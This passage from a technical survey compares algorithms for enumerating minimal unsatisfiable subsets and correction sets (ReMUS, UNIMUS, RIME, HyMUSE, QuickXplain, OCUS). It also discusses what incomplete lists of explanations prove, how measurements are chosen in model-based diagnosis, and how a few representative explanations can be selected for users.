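Bendík and colleagues compared ReMUS with MARCO on 292 instances made of clauses, also from the 2011 competition, and 433 instances of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which adds arithmetic and similar reasoning to propositional logic. Within 3,600 seconds, ReMUS found more MUSes on 162 of the clause instances and MARCO on 76. On the SMT instances, ReMUS found more on 118 and MARCO on 15. Both programs listed every MUS on only 24 clause instances but on 245 SMT instances, so a complete list is sometimes possible.

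Smaller seeds matter most where shrinking is slow. The inconsistent subsets that solvers for clauses return are usually small, so even a huge seed can be shrunk quickly. Solvers for linear temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time, generally don't return such subsets. Bendík later tested the programs on 100 generated sets of formulas in this logic. TOME found more MUSes than MARCO on 99 of them, and ReMUS found more than TOME on 80. On clauses, TOME did slightly worse than MARCO.

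### Saving checks with earlier answers

Every MUS shares at least one member with every MCS, so if the set being shrunk contains only one member of a known MCS, that member has to stay. In the car order, once the MCS {C2, C3, C5} is known, a program that has shrunk its set to {C1, C3, C4} can keep C3 without calling the solver.

Bacchus and Katsirelos built their program MCSMUS around known MCSes. Its shrink procedure is part of the enumerator and can no longer be swapped for another. The program records every consistent set it finds while shrinking and uses these sets to speed up later shrinks. It can also extract several MUSes from one seed, but it works only on clauses.

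UNIMUS, which Bendík developed with Černá, also works only on clauses, and it can often find an inconsistent seed without a solver. Suppose it has found the MUS {C1, C5, C6} in the car order and removes C6, "not x3". Since the three clauses conflict, any assignment that satisfies C1 and C5 must make x3 true. C1 also requires x1 to be true, which contradicts C2, so {C1, C2, C5} is inconsistent. This set is new because it doesn't contain the known MUS, and shrinking it gives {C1, C2}.

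Such deductions take polynomial time, but they don't always succeed. On 161 of the 248 instances with at least five MUSes, they produced more than 90 per cent of the MUSes that UNIMUS found. On 49 instances they produced none, and 40 of those belong to one family of similar problems. UNIMUS also searches mainly among clauses that belong to MUSes it has already found, so its seeds tend to be small.

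The table compares the programs on 291 clause instances with a limit of 3,600 seconds. Bendík left out the 27 or 28 instances on which all the programs found every MUS.

| Program | Compared with | Instances with more MUSes | Instances with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOME | MARCO | 112 | 131 |
| ReMUS | MARCO | 186 | 59 |
| ReMUS | MCSMUS | 117 | 133 |
| UNIMUS | MARCO | 242 | 9 |
| UNIMUS | MCSMUS | 195 | 57 |
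| UNIMUS | ReMUS | 187 | 63 |

UNIMUS often outperformed the other algorithms by several orders of magnitude. That margin is convincing for clauses, but ReMUS is the safer choice for a new kind of constraint because it only needs a way to check consistency.

### Listing only the corrections

The solver's task can be easier when the user wants only repairs, not conflicts. A program that lists MCSes can combine the map and the constraints in one formula, so that the solver returns only sets that are both unexplored and consistent. When the formula has no solutions left, the list of MCSes is complete. Two dedicated enumerators, MCSLS and FLINT, work this way, as does the first phase of CAMUS.

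On a two-route chain with 100 steps, a program that lists only MCSes can stop after finding 402 of them and making one last solver call, whereas MARCO would also have to find 2^100 MUSes. One call is enough because deciding whether another consistent set exists is a problem in NP. MUSes have no equally simple stopping test, because another inconsistent set would have to fail under every assignment, and an ordinary solver cannot check whether such a set exists in one call.

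RIME, another program by Bendík and Černá, finds consistent sets by changing one variable at a time. Take the MSS {C2, C3, C4, C5, C6}, which is satisfied when all three variables are false. To bring back C1, RIME makes x1 true and drops the clauses that contain "not x1", which are C2, C3 and C5. The remaining set, {C1, C4, C6}, must be consistent, and here it is already the next MSS. Making x2 true then brings back C3 but loses C4, which gives {C1, C3, C6}. Changing x3 gives the other two MSSes in the same way.

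In a test with 291 clause instances and a limit of 3,600 seconds, RIME, MARCO, MCSLS and FLINT all finished on 27. Of the other 264, RIME found more MSSes than MARCO on 217, than MCSLS on 185 and than FLINT on 149. On the 91 instances where every program found at least 5,000 MSSes, RIME used a median of 5,656 consistency checks to find the first 5,000, compared with 24,002 for MCSLS and 29,432 for MARCO.

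RIME needed less than one check per MSS on 55 of the 291 instances. This does not contradict the lower bound of one check for each MUS and MCS, because RIME also draws conclusions from the literals in the clauses. However, it stops only when the map leaves no subset unexplored, which requires finding all the MUSes. On the two-route chain, it would probably find the 402 MCSes quickly and then keep searching until it had found all 2^100 MUSes.

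### Learned guidance

Some recent programs use machine learning to decide which constraints to try. NeuroMUSX, by Moriyama, Watanabe and Inoue (2023), uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between variables and clauses, to trim inconsistent sets before shrinking them to MUSes. GRAPE-MUST, from *Graph Pruning for Enumeration of Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2024), trains such a network to remove clauses from the whole formula while keeping it inconsistent, then passes the rest to an ordinary enumerator. It showed promising results on problems larger than those it was trained on. But the enumerator cannot find any MUS that contains a removed clause, so even a complete list for the smaller formula may omit some of the original's MUSes.

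Both methods need to know which variables occur in which clauses. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (Ijima and Yawata, April 2026) introduces HyMUSE, which needs only a consistency check. HyMUSE builds a hypergraph whose vertices are the constraints and whose edges are the MUSes and MCSes found so far. A neural network passes information back and forth between the constraints and the sets that contain them, and so learns which constraints play similar roles in the known conflicts.

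MARCO or another enumerator still chooses the seeds. If a seed is inconsistent, the network (the "agent") deletes constraints from it one at a time, without any consistency checks, until it decides to finish. The resulting set is a guess at a MUS, and a correction step turns it into a real one:

1. Check the proposed set.
2. If it is consistent, the agent has deleted too much. Put the deleted constraints back, the most recent first, until the set is inconsistent.
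3. Apply the ordinary shrink procedure.

For example, if the seed is all six clauses and the agent deletes C2, C3, C4 and then C5, the remaining set {C1, C6} is consistent, so the correction step restores C5 to get {C1, C5, C6}. Confirming that all three clauses are necessary takes three more checks, for five in total instead of the usual six. If the agent had stopped before deleting C5, four checks would have been enough. With bad guesses, the correction can take up to twice as many checks as ordinary shrinking, but the result is always a MUS. For consistent seeds, the agent proposes additions, and a mirror-image correction produces an MSS.

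The agent learns by reinforcement learning. It tries different deletions and receives a score, which is highest when the correction step needs only the checks that confirm a perfect guess. Ijima and Yawata trained it together with MARCO on random sets of clauses with 5 to 20 variables. They compared MARCO with and without the agent on about 500 instances of each of four types, allowing 10,000 consistency checks per instance. The second column of the table gives the average ratio of MUSes and MSSes found with the agent to those found without it. The next two columns give the average number of checks per MUS or MSS.

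| Problem type | Ratio of results found | Checks without agent | Checks with agent | Agent calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses, 5 to 20 variables | 1.79 | 85 | 44 | 48 |
| Clauses, 20 to 40 variables | 2.46 | 196 | 81 | 127 |
| Graph colouring | 2.32 | 996 | 478 | 673 |
| SMT | 1.30 | 136 | 117 | 94 |

The agent improved results on the last three types even though it had never seen such problems in training. The untrained agent gave no improvement over 10,000 checks, so the gains come from training. The trained agent helps less reliably on SMT, where the ratio varied widely between instances.

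The agent transferred less well to other enumerators. On the smaller clause problems, it increased the number of sets TOME found by 11 per cent but reduced the number ReMUS found by 25 per cent. ReMUS already chooses small seeds, so the agent has less work to save. Without any agent, ReMUS found 3.29 times as many sets as plain MARCO, well above the number MARCO found with the agent. When Ijima and Yawata trained an agent with ReMUS, it still reduced the number of sets found on the smaller problems. On the larger ones, it raised the number from 2.00 to 3.01 times that of plain MARCO, the best result of any combination on those problems.

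These comparisons count checks and leave out the time the network takes. On the smaller clause problems, the agent saves about 0.83 checks per call, so it saves time only if a call takes less than 0.83 times as long as a check. For SMT, a call has to take less than a quarter as long as a check. A solver needs very little time to check a problem with 20 variables, so the agent probably slows MARCO down on the problems in its training set. It makes more sense where each check runs a long simulation or a large optimisation.

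### What a faster search leaves unchanged

None of these methods reduces the number of MUSes or MCSes. Each additional contradictory pair doubles the number of MCSes, so a program that runs twice as fast can complete the list for one more pair in the same time. HyMUSE's best ratio, 2.46, would add 1.3 pairs, and a program a thousand times as fast as MARCO would add ten. Even with a millionfold speed-up, printing all 2^127 MUSes of the car-configuration instance would take about 2 × 10^20 years.

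An algorithm that finds more MUSes than another may not complete the list much more often. UNIMUS found more MUSes than MARCO on most instances, but in Bendík and Meel's 2021 test of counting programs, where both had to produce complete lists, UNIMUS finished on only about 4 per cent more instances.

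## What does an incomplete list of explanations establish?

When a time limit stops an enumerator, every MUS and MCS it has already printed is still correct. Each listed MUS is a conflict, so restoring consistency requires removing at least one of its members, and each listed MCS is a repair, so removing all its members restores consistency. Some conclusions about the whole knowledge base can be drawn from any partial list, but others require a complete one.

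### Conclusions that hold for any list

Every correction must remove at least one constraint from every MUS, listed or not. If a list contains d MUSes, no two of which share a constraint, every correction must remove a different constraint from each and so has at least d members.

The smallest set that hits all the listed MUSes can give a better bound than counting disjoint MUSes. Suppose a table has three rows with different addresses for Brown, so that any two of them conflict. Any two of these conflicts share a row, so counting disjoint conflicts shows only that at least one row must be removed. But no row is in all three conflicts, so at least two must be removed.

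A listed MCS gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest repair. If 100 people have two addresses each, every repair deletes at least 100 rows, because it must delete at least one from each of the 100 conflicts. Any listed MCS has exactly 100 rows, so the conflicts and a single MCS are enough to prove that no smaller repair exists, even though the list lacks nearly all of the 2^100 MCSes.

Breaking the listed conflicts may not restore consistency. If someone knows only {C1, C3, C4} and {C1, C5, C6} in the car order, then {C1} and {C3, C5} both break everything on the list, and a consistency check has to separate them:

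- Without C1, the other clauses are consistent, so {C1} is a correction.
- Without C3 and C5, the clauses C1 and C2 still contradict each other. The check fails, and shrinking the remaining clauses gives the missing MUS, {C1, C2}.

A program that misses some conflicts may propose repairs that do not work, but it never rules out one that does. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) makes this point about GDE, a "general diagnostic engine" for circuits. By contrast, every repair on a partial list of repairs works, but the list may omit the one the user needs.

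Partial lists of MCSes are also unreliable for constructing conflicts, which is why CAMUS has to finish its first phase before it starts the second. If only {C1} and {C2, C3, C5} are known in the car order, their minimal hitting sets are {C1, C2}, {C1, C3} and {C1, C5}, and only {C1, C2} is a MUS. The set {C1, C3}, for example, is consistent, and it contains nothing from {C2, C4, C6}, an MCS not yet found. A customer given {C1, C3} as an explanation would read "you want a tow bar, and a tow bar needs the large battery", which is not a contradiction.

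An incomplete list of MCSes can still prove that a set is consistent. For example, {C1, C4, C6} shares no member with the MCS {C2, C3, C5}, so it lies inside a known MSS and needs no solver check. If a set intersects every known MCS, that does not prove that it is inconsistent unless the list is complete or a solver confirms the conflict.

CAMUS finds MCSes in order of size, so if it stops after finishing size k, it has found every MCS with at most k members.

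### Conclusions that need the complete list

Suppose a program lists 1,024 MUSes of the two-route chain with 100 steps that differ only in their routes through the last ten steps. Together they contain 222 of the 402 clauses. The other 180 clauses seem to play no part in the inconsistency because they are in none of the listed MUSes, but each is in half of all the chain's MUSes.

The frequencies in this list are just as misleading. Another 180 clauses, on the listed route through the first 90 steps, appear in all 1,024 listed MUSes, but each is in only half of the complete collection. Removing any one of them would break every listed conflict but leave the knowledge base inconsistent, because the other route through that step is intact. One consistency check would be enough to detect the remaining inconsistency, but showing that an unlisted constraint is in no MUS can be much harder, as explained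 earlier.

A long list may also contain only a tiny fraction of all the explanations. On the car-configuration instance with 2^127 MUSes, CAMUS printed more than ten million before timing out, which is about one in every 10^31.

The rate of output does not indicate how many results are left. On one instance, Liffiton and Sakallah saw periods with few new MUSes, but the overall rate stayed roughly constant for the full ten minutes, so a pause does not mean that the search is nearly over. Conversely, MARCO can keep running for years after printing the last MUS. The share of subsets already explored does not indicate how many results are left either. In the car order, the MCS {C1} settles half of the 64 subsets but is only one of eight results. Judging how much of a list is missing requires a separate estimate of the total, such as AMUSIC's.

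### Which explanations come first

Bendík and colleagues point out that most enumerators that look for large seeds accept any maximal unexplored set the solver returns. The solver's internal order and the order of tests in the shrink procedure then determine which MUSes appear early.

This can hide a constraint for a long time. Suppose a customer wants 20 electrical extras, the wiring can supply nine, and MARCO's shrink procedure always tests extra 1 first. It deletes extra 1 whenever the seed has more than ten members, because the remaining extras still exceed the limit. As long as some MUS without extra 1 is unlisted, the map still allows the set of eleven made by adding extra 1 to that MUS, so the solver can return a seed that contains this set. MARCO can therefore print all 92,378 MUSes without extra 1 before it prints one with it. Someone who stopped the program halfway through the complete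 list would then find extra 1 in none of the listed MUSes, although all 20 extras play the same role.

The designs of the other programs introduce their own biases. ReMUS stays inside a shrinking set of constraints, UNIMUS favours clauses from MUSes it has already found, and CAMUS lists large corrections last. In the car order, C2 is in four of the five MCSes, but CAMUS does not list it until the search reaches MCSes of size three.

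Shuffling the constraints before each run does not produce a fair sample of the MUSes. If the deletion procedure runs once on each of the 720 orders of the car-order clauses, it returns {C1, C2} 384 times and each of the other two MUSes 168 times. The procedure always keeps C1, but it deletes any other clause it tests while a MUS without that clause remains. {C1, C2} has only one clause that can be deleted this way, while the larger MUSes have two each and so are more likely to be broken. As a result, C2 appears in 53 per cent of the results, although it belongs to only one of the three MUSes.

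### Using a few diagnoses to choose a question

Someone repairing a machine wants to know what is broken. Siddiqi and Huang note that a system can have exponentially many diagnoses, but that only one corresponds to the actual faults. Sequential diagnosis looks for that one by taking measurements, and a partial list of diagnoses is often enough to choose which measurements to take.

De Kleer and Williams illustrate this with a circuit of three multipliers, M1 to M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3. With the given inputs, every multiplier should output 6 and both adders 12, but A1 outputs 10. The minimal diagnoses are {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}.

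GDE chooses the next measurement to minimize the expected entropy, where entropy measures how uncertain the diagnosis is. If the diagnoses have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy is −(p1 log p1 + p2 log p2 + …). It is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. To find the expected entropy for a measurement, GDE averages the entropy after each possible result, weighted by that result's probability.

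If each component fails with probability 0.01, {A1} and {M1} each have a probability of 0.478. Measuring the output of M1 separates them, since the correct value of 6 rules out {M1} and a value of 4 shows that M1 is faulty. On a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 means no information, this measurement scores 0.28. Measuring the outputs of M2 and M3 scores 0.94 and 0.97, respectively.

De Kleer and Williams say that in practice this choice requires only the more probable diagnoses. *Focusing on Probable Diagnoses* (De Kleer, 1991) later reported strategies against combinatorial explosion that made diagnosis practical for devices with about 3,000 components. Without careful design, the method fails on devices with more than a handful of components.

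*DynamicHS* (2020) describes the usual process as a loop. A program computes a few "leading" diagnoses, typically the most probable or the smallest, and uses them to select an informative measurement. A person or machine takes the measurement, and the program adds the result to what is known about the system and computes new leading diagnoses.

The loop can work with very short lists because each answer also rules out diagnoses that the program has never computed. In the example of 100 people with two addresses each, any two repairs differ about at least one person, so the program can ask which of that person's addresses is right. The answer eliminates half of the remaining repairs. After 100 questions, only one of the 2^100 repairs remains, and the program has needed only two repairs to choose each question.

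The general algorithm in *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach* (2017) likewise requires only two leading diagnoses per round. If it can find only one, that is the only minimal diagnosis left. But the method depends on someone answering its questions correctly.

An unrepresentative list therefore tends to require extra questions without making the elimination wrong. Deciding when to stop is riskier. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one diagnosis approaches a probability of, say, 0.9, or a higher threshold if a mistake would be serious. In one of their examples, this rule would give the wrong answer. M2 and A2 are both faulty, and their errors cancel at the output of A2. Once M1 turns out to be working, {A1} has a probability of 0.942, so stopping at 0.9 would mean diagnosing A1 as faulty when it works. Two more measurements raise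 the probability of the correct diagnosis, {A2, M2}, from below 0.01 to 0.970.

GDE included all the possible diagnoses in that example, so its probabilities were correct for the assumed failure rates. Probabilities calculated from a partial list can be badly wrong. If a program has found only two of the 2^100 equally likely address repairs and scales their probabilities to add up to 1, each gets 0.5 instead of about 10^−30.

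### Random or most probable diagnoses?

A list of the most probable diagnoses is a biased sample, so one might expect a random sample to lead to better questions. Rodler (2022), in *Random vs. Best-First*, tested this on faulty knowledge bases. One of Rodler's small examples shows what can go wrong. It has five rules:

1. A excludes B.
2. A implies B.
3. A excludes C.
4. B implies C.
5. A implies B or C.

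Together they make A impossible, but the user knows that A is possible. The table shows the four minimal diagnoses and the answers each predicts to two possible questions.

| Rules removed | Probability | Does A imply C? | Does A without B imply C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.37 | yes | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 0.175 | no | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.175 | yes | yes |
| 2 and 5 | 0.28 | no | no |

With all four diagnoses, "does A imply C?" is the better question because it splits the probability almost evenly, 0.545 to 0.455, while the other question splits it 0.72 to 0.28. If the sample lacks the diagnosis in the top row, the other question looks better, because "does A imply C?" now splits the probability 0.28 to 0.72 and the other splits it about 0.55 to 0.45. If the sample contains only the two diagnoses that predict "no" to "does A imply C?", that question appears useless.

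Rodler's experiments used eight real knowledge bases with 50 to 33,203 axioms and 7 to 1,782 minimal diagnoses. They compared samples of the most probable diagnoses ("best-first"), random ones and the least probable ones, as well as a faster approximation of each. The approximate random method shuffled the axioms before computing each diagnosis. The experiments used samples of 2, 6, 10, 20 or 50 diagnoses and four rules for choosing questions. For each combination, Rodler ran ten sessions, each with a different randomly chosen target diagnosis. A session ended when only one minimal diagnosis remained.

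A separate experiment compared estimates from each sample with the true values for all the minimal diagnoses. Random samples were best overall at estimating what share of the diagnoses an answer would rule out. With 20 or more diagnoses, their estimates always correlated at 0.9 or higher with the true values, while every other method sometimes fell below 0.7. Shuffling gave the worst estimates of this share, so it did not reproduce a random sample here either. Best-first samples were better at estimating how likely each answer was, because a few probable diagnoses often held most of the total probability.

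The table shows which type of sample ranked first at each size. Rodler left out the estimates for samples of two because samples that small allowed too few informative questions.

| Diagnoses in sample | Share ruled out | Probability of answer | Fewest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | best-first |
| 6 | best-first | best-first | best-first |
| 10 | random | best-first | random |
| 20 | random | best-first | shuffled |
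| 50 | random | best-first | shuffled |

Across all the sessions, best-first samples ranked best for keeping the number of questions low. They also did best with two common rules for choosing questions, one that minimises entropy and one that tries to rule out half of the listed diagnoses whatever the answer. The result for the second rule surprised Rodler, because that rule ignores probabilities and depends only on the share of diagnoses each answer would rule out, which random samples estimate better.

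Best-first samples did worst with a risky rule that picks the question that could eliminate the most diagnoses at once. On a knowledge base with 50 axioms and 90 minimal diagnoses, best-first samples of 50 diagnoses led to 58 questions, while random samples of the same size led to 25. Asking whether each axiom was correct would have taken only 50 questions.

Larger samples improved the estimates but did not generally reduce the number of questions, and sometimes increased it. Rodler suggests this is because all four rules look only one question ahead, so a more accurate estimate does not necessarily lead to a better sequence of questions. This favours short lists, since computing more diagnoses takes time and may not help. When Rodler assumed that each question takes one or ten minutes, best-first samples gave the shortest sessions overall, and he recommends them for lists of fewer than ten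 diagnoses.

How much to compute before taking another measurement depends on the resources a measurement requires. De Kleer and Raiman (1995), in *Trading Off the Costs of Inference vs. Probing in Diagnosis*, proposed a program that weighs further computation against another measurement at every step. It behaves like GDE when measurements are resource-intensive, and reaches a diagnosis with far fewer total resources when computation is. Pill and de Kleer, in *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms*, also stress that comparisons between diagnosis programs depend on how one samples the problems and measures resource use.

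Rodler's results are good evidence that a short, biased list can guide questions well, but they come from knowledge bases whose minimal diagnoses a computer could list completely within minutes. He needed the complete lists to draw random samples and calculate the true values. He did not test whether best-first samples do as well when there are 10^30 diagnoses, and nobody could list that many to draw random samples for comparison.

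## How can a system choose the few explanations it shows?

A biased list of diagnoses can still lead to good questions, because the system corrects the list after each answer. A user who reads three explanations and then decides which constraints to give up gets no such correction, so the choice of those three matters. The system could show the smallest conflict, the conflict among the constraints the user cares about most, the easiest conflict to follow, or a group of explanations that covers as many constraints as possible.

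These rules can disagree even on five constraints. O'Sullivan, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2007), in *Representative Explanations for Over-Constrained Problems*, describe a customer who wants four options for a car and has a limited budget:

- budget: the options cost at most 3,000 in total
- rack: a roof rack, for 500
- convertible: an opening roof, for 500
- CD: a CD player, for 500
- leather: leather seats, for 2,600

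A hard rule forbids a roof rack on a convertible. The leather seats leave only 400 of the budget, too little for any other option. The MUSes are {rack, convertible}, {budget, rack, leather}, {budget, convertible, leather} and {budget, CD, leather}. The MCSes are {budget, rack}, {budget, convertible}, {rack, leather}, {convertible, leather} and {rack, convertible, CD}.

### The smallest conflict

The smallest MUS is the one with the fewest members, here {rack, convertible}. There may be far too many MUSes to find it by listing and comparing them all. Listing the MCSes first has the same problem. *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Extracting Smallest Minimal Unsatisfiable Subformulas* (Liffiton, Mneimneh and colleagues, 2008) gives a formula of 11 clauses that has 24 MCSes but only three MUSes, with four, five and six clauses.

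Ignatiev, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Smallest MUS Extraction with Minimal Hitting Set Dualization*, use a loop that finds MCSes only as it needs them:

1. Find a smallest hitting set of the MCSes known so far. At the start none are known, so this is the empty set.
2. Check whether it is consistent. If it is not, it is a smallest MUS, and the search ends.
3. If it is consistent, grow it to an MSS, add the corresponding MCS to the known ones and return to step 1.

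The table shows a run on the car options, where the grow procedure tests the constraints in the order of the list above.

| Round | Proposed set | Consistent | New MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty set | yes | {convertible, leather} |
| 2 | {convertible} | yes | {rack, leather} |
| 3 | {leather} | yes | {rack, convertible, CD} |
| 4 | {rack, convertible} | no | – |

The loop stops after finding three of the five MCSes. It can stop there because every MUS hits every MCS, and hitting these three takes at least two members, so no MUS can be smaller than the proposed set.

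The loop never proposes the same set twice, because the MCS it adds after each proposal shares no member with that proposal. If the smallest MUS has s members, every proposal has at most s. For 100 contradictory pairs, there are 2^100 MCSes, but the 200 constraints form only 20,101 sets of at most two, so the loop needs at most 20,101 rounds.

When the smallest MUS is large, the loop may need exponentially many rounds. For the customer who wants 20 electrical extras in a car with wiring for nine, every MUS has ten members and every MCS has 11. The loop has to rule out every set of nine extras before it can reach a set of ten. Only one MCS rules out a given set of nine, the one made up of the other 11 extras, so the loop has to find all 167,960 MCSes. The deletion procedure would find a MUS of the same size in 20 checks, but it would not prove that no smaller one exists.

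Each round also requires finding a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2016) describes the trade-off for MaxHS, a program that finds smallest corrections using the same loop with the roles of unsatisfiable subsets and corrections swapped. MaxHS makes simpler solver calls, but it may need exponentially more of them.

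A run that stops early still gives limits on the size of the smallest MUS. If the current proposal has 12 members, no MUS has fewer than 12, and any MUS found by shrinking gives an upper limit. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) computes such limits for systems of linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The two limits matched on about half of 30 test instances, each with at most 1,000 removable elements.

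These elements included the inequalities, the bounds on each unknown, and the requirement that each unknown be a whole number. Where Fischetti also tried making only the inequalities removable, even a standard version of the loop closed the gap in almost all runs. The choice of which elements can be removed therefore affects how hard the search is. On one instance, exact arithmetic showed that a supposed conflict was actually consistent, even though the official checker of a solver competition had accepted it as a conflict.

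The smallest MUS may not be much smaller than an ordinary one. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) presents X-MILP, a method for explaining optimisation results. If a user asks why activity 24 in a project does not finish before time 41, X-MILP adds one constraint requiring it to finish before then and another requiring the whole project to take no longer than in the optimal schedule. If this makes the constraints inconsistent, a MUS gives the reasons.

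X-MILP uses whichever MUS a commercial solver returns. Lera-Leri and colleagues also computed smallest MUSes for comparison. According to Fischetti, the smallest MUSes had at least three fewer constraints than the solver's in only 7 per cent of instances, and took about 10,000 times as long to find. For problems like these, proving that an explanation is the smallest is hardly worth the extra time.

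### The conflict among the most important constraints

Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, starts from a ranking of the constraints instead of their number. The preferred MUS avoids the least important constraint if any MUS does, then the next least important if possible, and so on up the ranking. The deletion procedure returns this MUS if it tests the least important constraint first. QuickXplain returns the same one, usually with far fewer checks:

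1. Split the ranked constraints into a more important half and a less important half.
2. Check the more important half alone. If it is inconsistent, discard the less important half and start again on what remains.
3. Otherwise, hold the more important half fixed and reduce the less important half, by the same method, to the members needed for a conflict.
4. Hold those members fixed and reduce the more important half in the same way.

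Suppose the customer ranks the budget first, then leather, CD, rack and convertible. Leather and the CD together cost 3,100, which exceeds the budget. The first three constraints are therefore inconsistent, and a single check eliminates both the rack and the convertible. Further checks show that all three are necessary, so the preferred MUS is {budget, CD, leather}. It shares no constraints with the smallest MUS.

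To find a MUS with k members among n constraints, QuickXplain needs at most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k checks. For a MUS of eight constraints among 1,024, that bound is 128 checks, compared with 1,024 for deletion. QuickXplain saves checks by discarding large groups of constraints at once, so its advantage disappears when most constraints belong to the MUS. If all n do, QuickXplain can need about 2n checks, twice as many as deletion.

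A system can also use the ranking to select corrections. If it goes through the constraints from most to least important and adds each one that is consistent with those already chosen, it keeps the budget and the leather seats and drops the other three options. The smallest corrections remove only two constraints, but each removes either the budget or the leather seats, which this customer ranks highest.

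QuickXplain needs little computation because it does not compare MUSes, and Junker reports that a leading industrial constraint tool uses it for explanations. But it follows the ranking strictly. If one MUS consists of the 100 most important constraints and another contains only the first and the 101st, QuickXplain returns the one with 100 members. A small change in the ranking can also change the answer completely. If the customer moves the leather seats to the bottom of the ranking, the preferred MUS becomes {rack, convertible}.

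### The cheapest conflict, one step at a time

In *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023) give each constraint a weight reflecting how hard it is to use in an argument. Their method, OCUS (for "optimal constrained unsatisfiable subset"), finds an inconsistent set with the lowest total weight, optionally subject to further conditions. It runs the same loop as for the smallest MUS but proposes the hitting set with the lowest total weight that meets the conditions. If all constraints have the same weight and there are no conditions, the result is a smallest MUS. Deciding whether there is an inconsistent set below a given total weight is Σ2-complete, as it is for size alone.

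Gamba and colleagues use it to explain solutions to logic puzzles. A puzzle is consistent, so, as with the ontologies, they first add the negation of the fact to be explained. A MUS then contains the clues and known facts that prove the fact. They repeat this until they have explained the whole solution, each time looking for the fact with the simplest proof.

Their running example has four clauses:

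- A: not x1 or not x2 or x3 (cost 60)
- B: not x1 or x2 or x3 (cost 60)
- C: x1 (cost 100)
- D: not x2 or not x3 (cost 100)

The only solution makes x1 and x3 true and x2 false. Each known fact has weight 1, and so does the negation of the fact to be proved.

| Step | Uses | Proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | x1 is true | 101 |
| 2 | A, B and x1 | x3 is true | 122 |
| 3 | D and x3 | x2 is false | 102 |

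Proving x3 in the first step would have cost 221, because it would have required A, B and C. Once x1 is known, the proof can use it at a cost of 1 instead of using C again at a cost of 100. The costs therefore favour short steps that build on earlier ones.

An older method computed a separate MUS for every fact still to be explained and chose the one with the best score. OCUS can search across all these facts at once by requiring the inconsistent set to contain the negation of exactly one of them. Otherwise, a set might contain the negations of two facts, and its inconsistency would prove only that at least one of the two is true.

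The effort depends heavily on which corrections the loop collects. In the example, finding the first step takes 12 rounds if the program uses each proposal's complement as a correction without growing the proposal. It takes six if the program first adds to the proposal every clause that the solver's assignment satisfies. The fastest version keeps a separate list of corrections for each unexplained fact, always works on the most promising one, and reuses the lists in later steps.

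Gamba and colleagues tested 403 puzzles, including sudokus and logic grid puzzles, allowing an hour for each. The fastest version of their method completely explained 311 of them, as many as a method that computes one ordinary MUS per fact, but the latter often missed much simpler steps. On the puzzles it finished, the fastest version took an average of 0.45 seconds per step, and 95 per cent of the steps took at most 0.7 seconds. It explained each of ten logic grid puzzles in between 23 seconds and just under five minutes, whereas an earlier heuristic took between 15 minutes and several hours.

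That is fast enough for a tutoring program, at least on puzzles of this size. But the proof of optimality covers only one step at a time. Always taking the next step with the lowest weight doesn't guarantee the lowest total weight for the whole puzzle, and these totals are only as meaningful as the weights assigned. Gamba and colleagues gave a weight of 100 to a clue specific to a logic grid puzzle and 60 to a rule common to all such puzzles, because they considered clues harder to use.

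### A few corrections that cover every constraint

A single conflict, however well chosen, does not tell the customer what to give up. O'Sullivan and colleagues therefore show several corrections, each with the constraints it keeps. They call such a selection representative if it meets two conditions:

1. Every constraint that some MSS keeps is kept in at least one of the explanations shown.
2. Every constraint that some MCS removes is removed in at least one of them.

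For the car options, these three explanations are enough:

| Give up | Keep |
|---|---|
| budget, rack | convertible, CD, leather |
| convertible, leather | budget, rack, CD |
| rack, convertible, CD | budget, leather |

Both conditions are necessary. The corrections {budget, rack}, {budget, convertible} and {rack, leather} meet the first, but all of them keep the CD player, so the customer might conclude that giving it up never helps. If {rack, leather} replaced the second row of the table, the three corrections would meet the second condition, but all of them would give up the roof rack, wrongly suggesting that no acceptable car can have one.

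If no explanation can be dropped from a representative selection, the selection has at most n explanations for n constraints. Each constraint has two possible roles, kept and removed, so there are 2n roles. The first explanation covers n of them, one per constraint. The second covers at least two more, because it keeps a constraint the first removes and removes one the first keeps. That leaves at most n − 2 roles, and each further explanation must cover at least one role that no other explanation covers, or it could be dropped. The selection therefore has at most n explanations. A single conflict containing all n constraints reaches this limit, since each of its n MCSes removes a different constraint.

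The selection can be much smaller than n. If 100 people have two addresses each, there are 2^100 repairs, but a representative selection needs only two, one that keeps everyone's first address and one that keeps everyone's second. Together they keep each of the 200 rows once and remove it once. But a reader who sees only this pair could easily think the choices go together, when each person's address can be chosen independently.

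The three car explanations have a similar gap. None of them keeps both the budget and the convertible, so a customer might think that a convertible is too expensive. But it costs only 500, and the missing correction {rack, leather} keeps the convertible, the CD player and the budget. O'Sullivan and colleagues mention a stricter version that covers pairs of constraints as well as single ones. For the car options, this version doesn't shorten the list, because covering every pair that can be kept together requires all five corrections.

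Finding a representative selection of explanations can be as hard as listing them all. One program, adapted from DAA, stops once every constraint has appeared in some MCS, then drops superfluous explanations. But if a constraint is in no MCS, the program can establish this only by finding every MCS.

O'Sullivan and colleagues tested the program on four restricted versions of a configuration problem for the Renault Mégane, with 30 randomly chosen user constraints per query. The median number of MCSes was between 8 and 17, depending on the version, while representative selections had a median of three. The program found the last explanation it needed in 48 to 67 per cent of the time that complete listing took. But because some constraints were in no MCS, it then kept running and took 13 to 30 per cent longer overall than complete listing.

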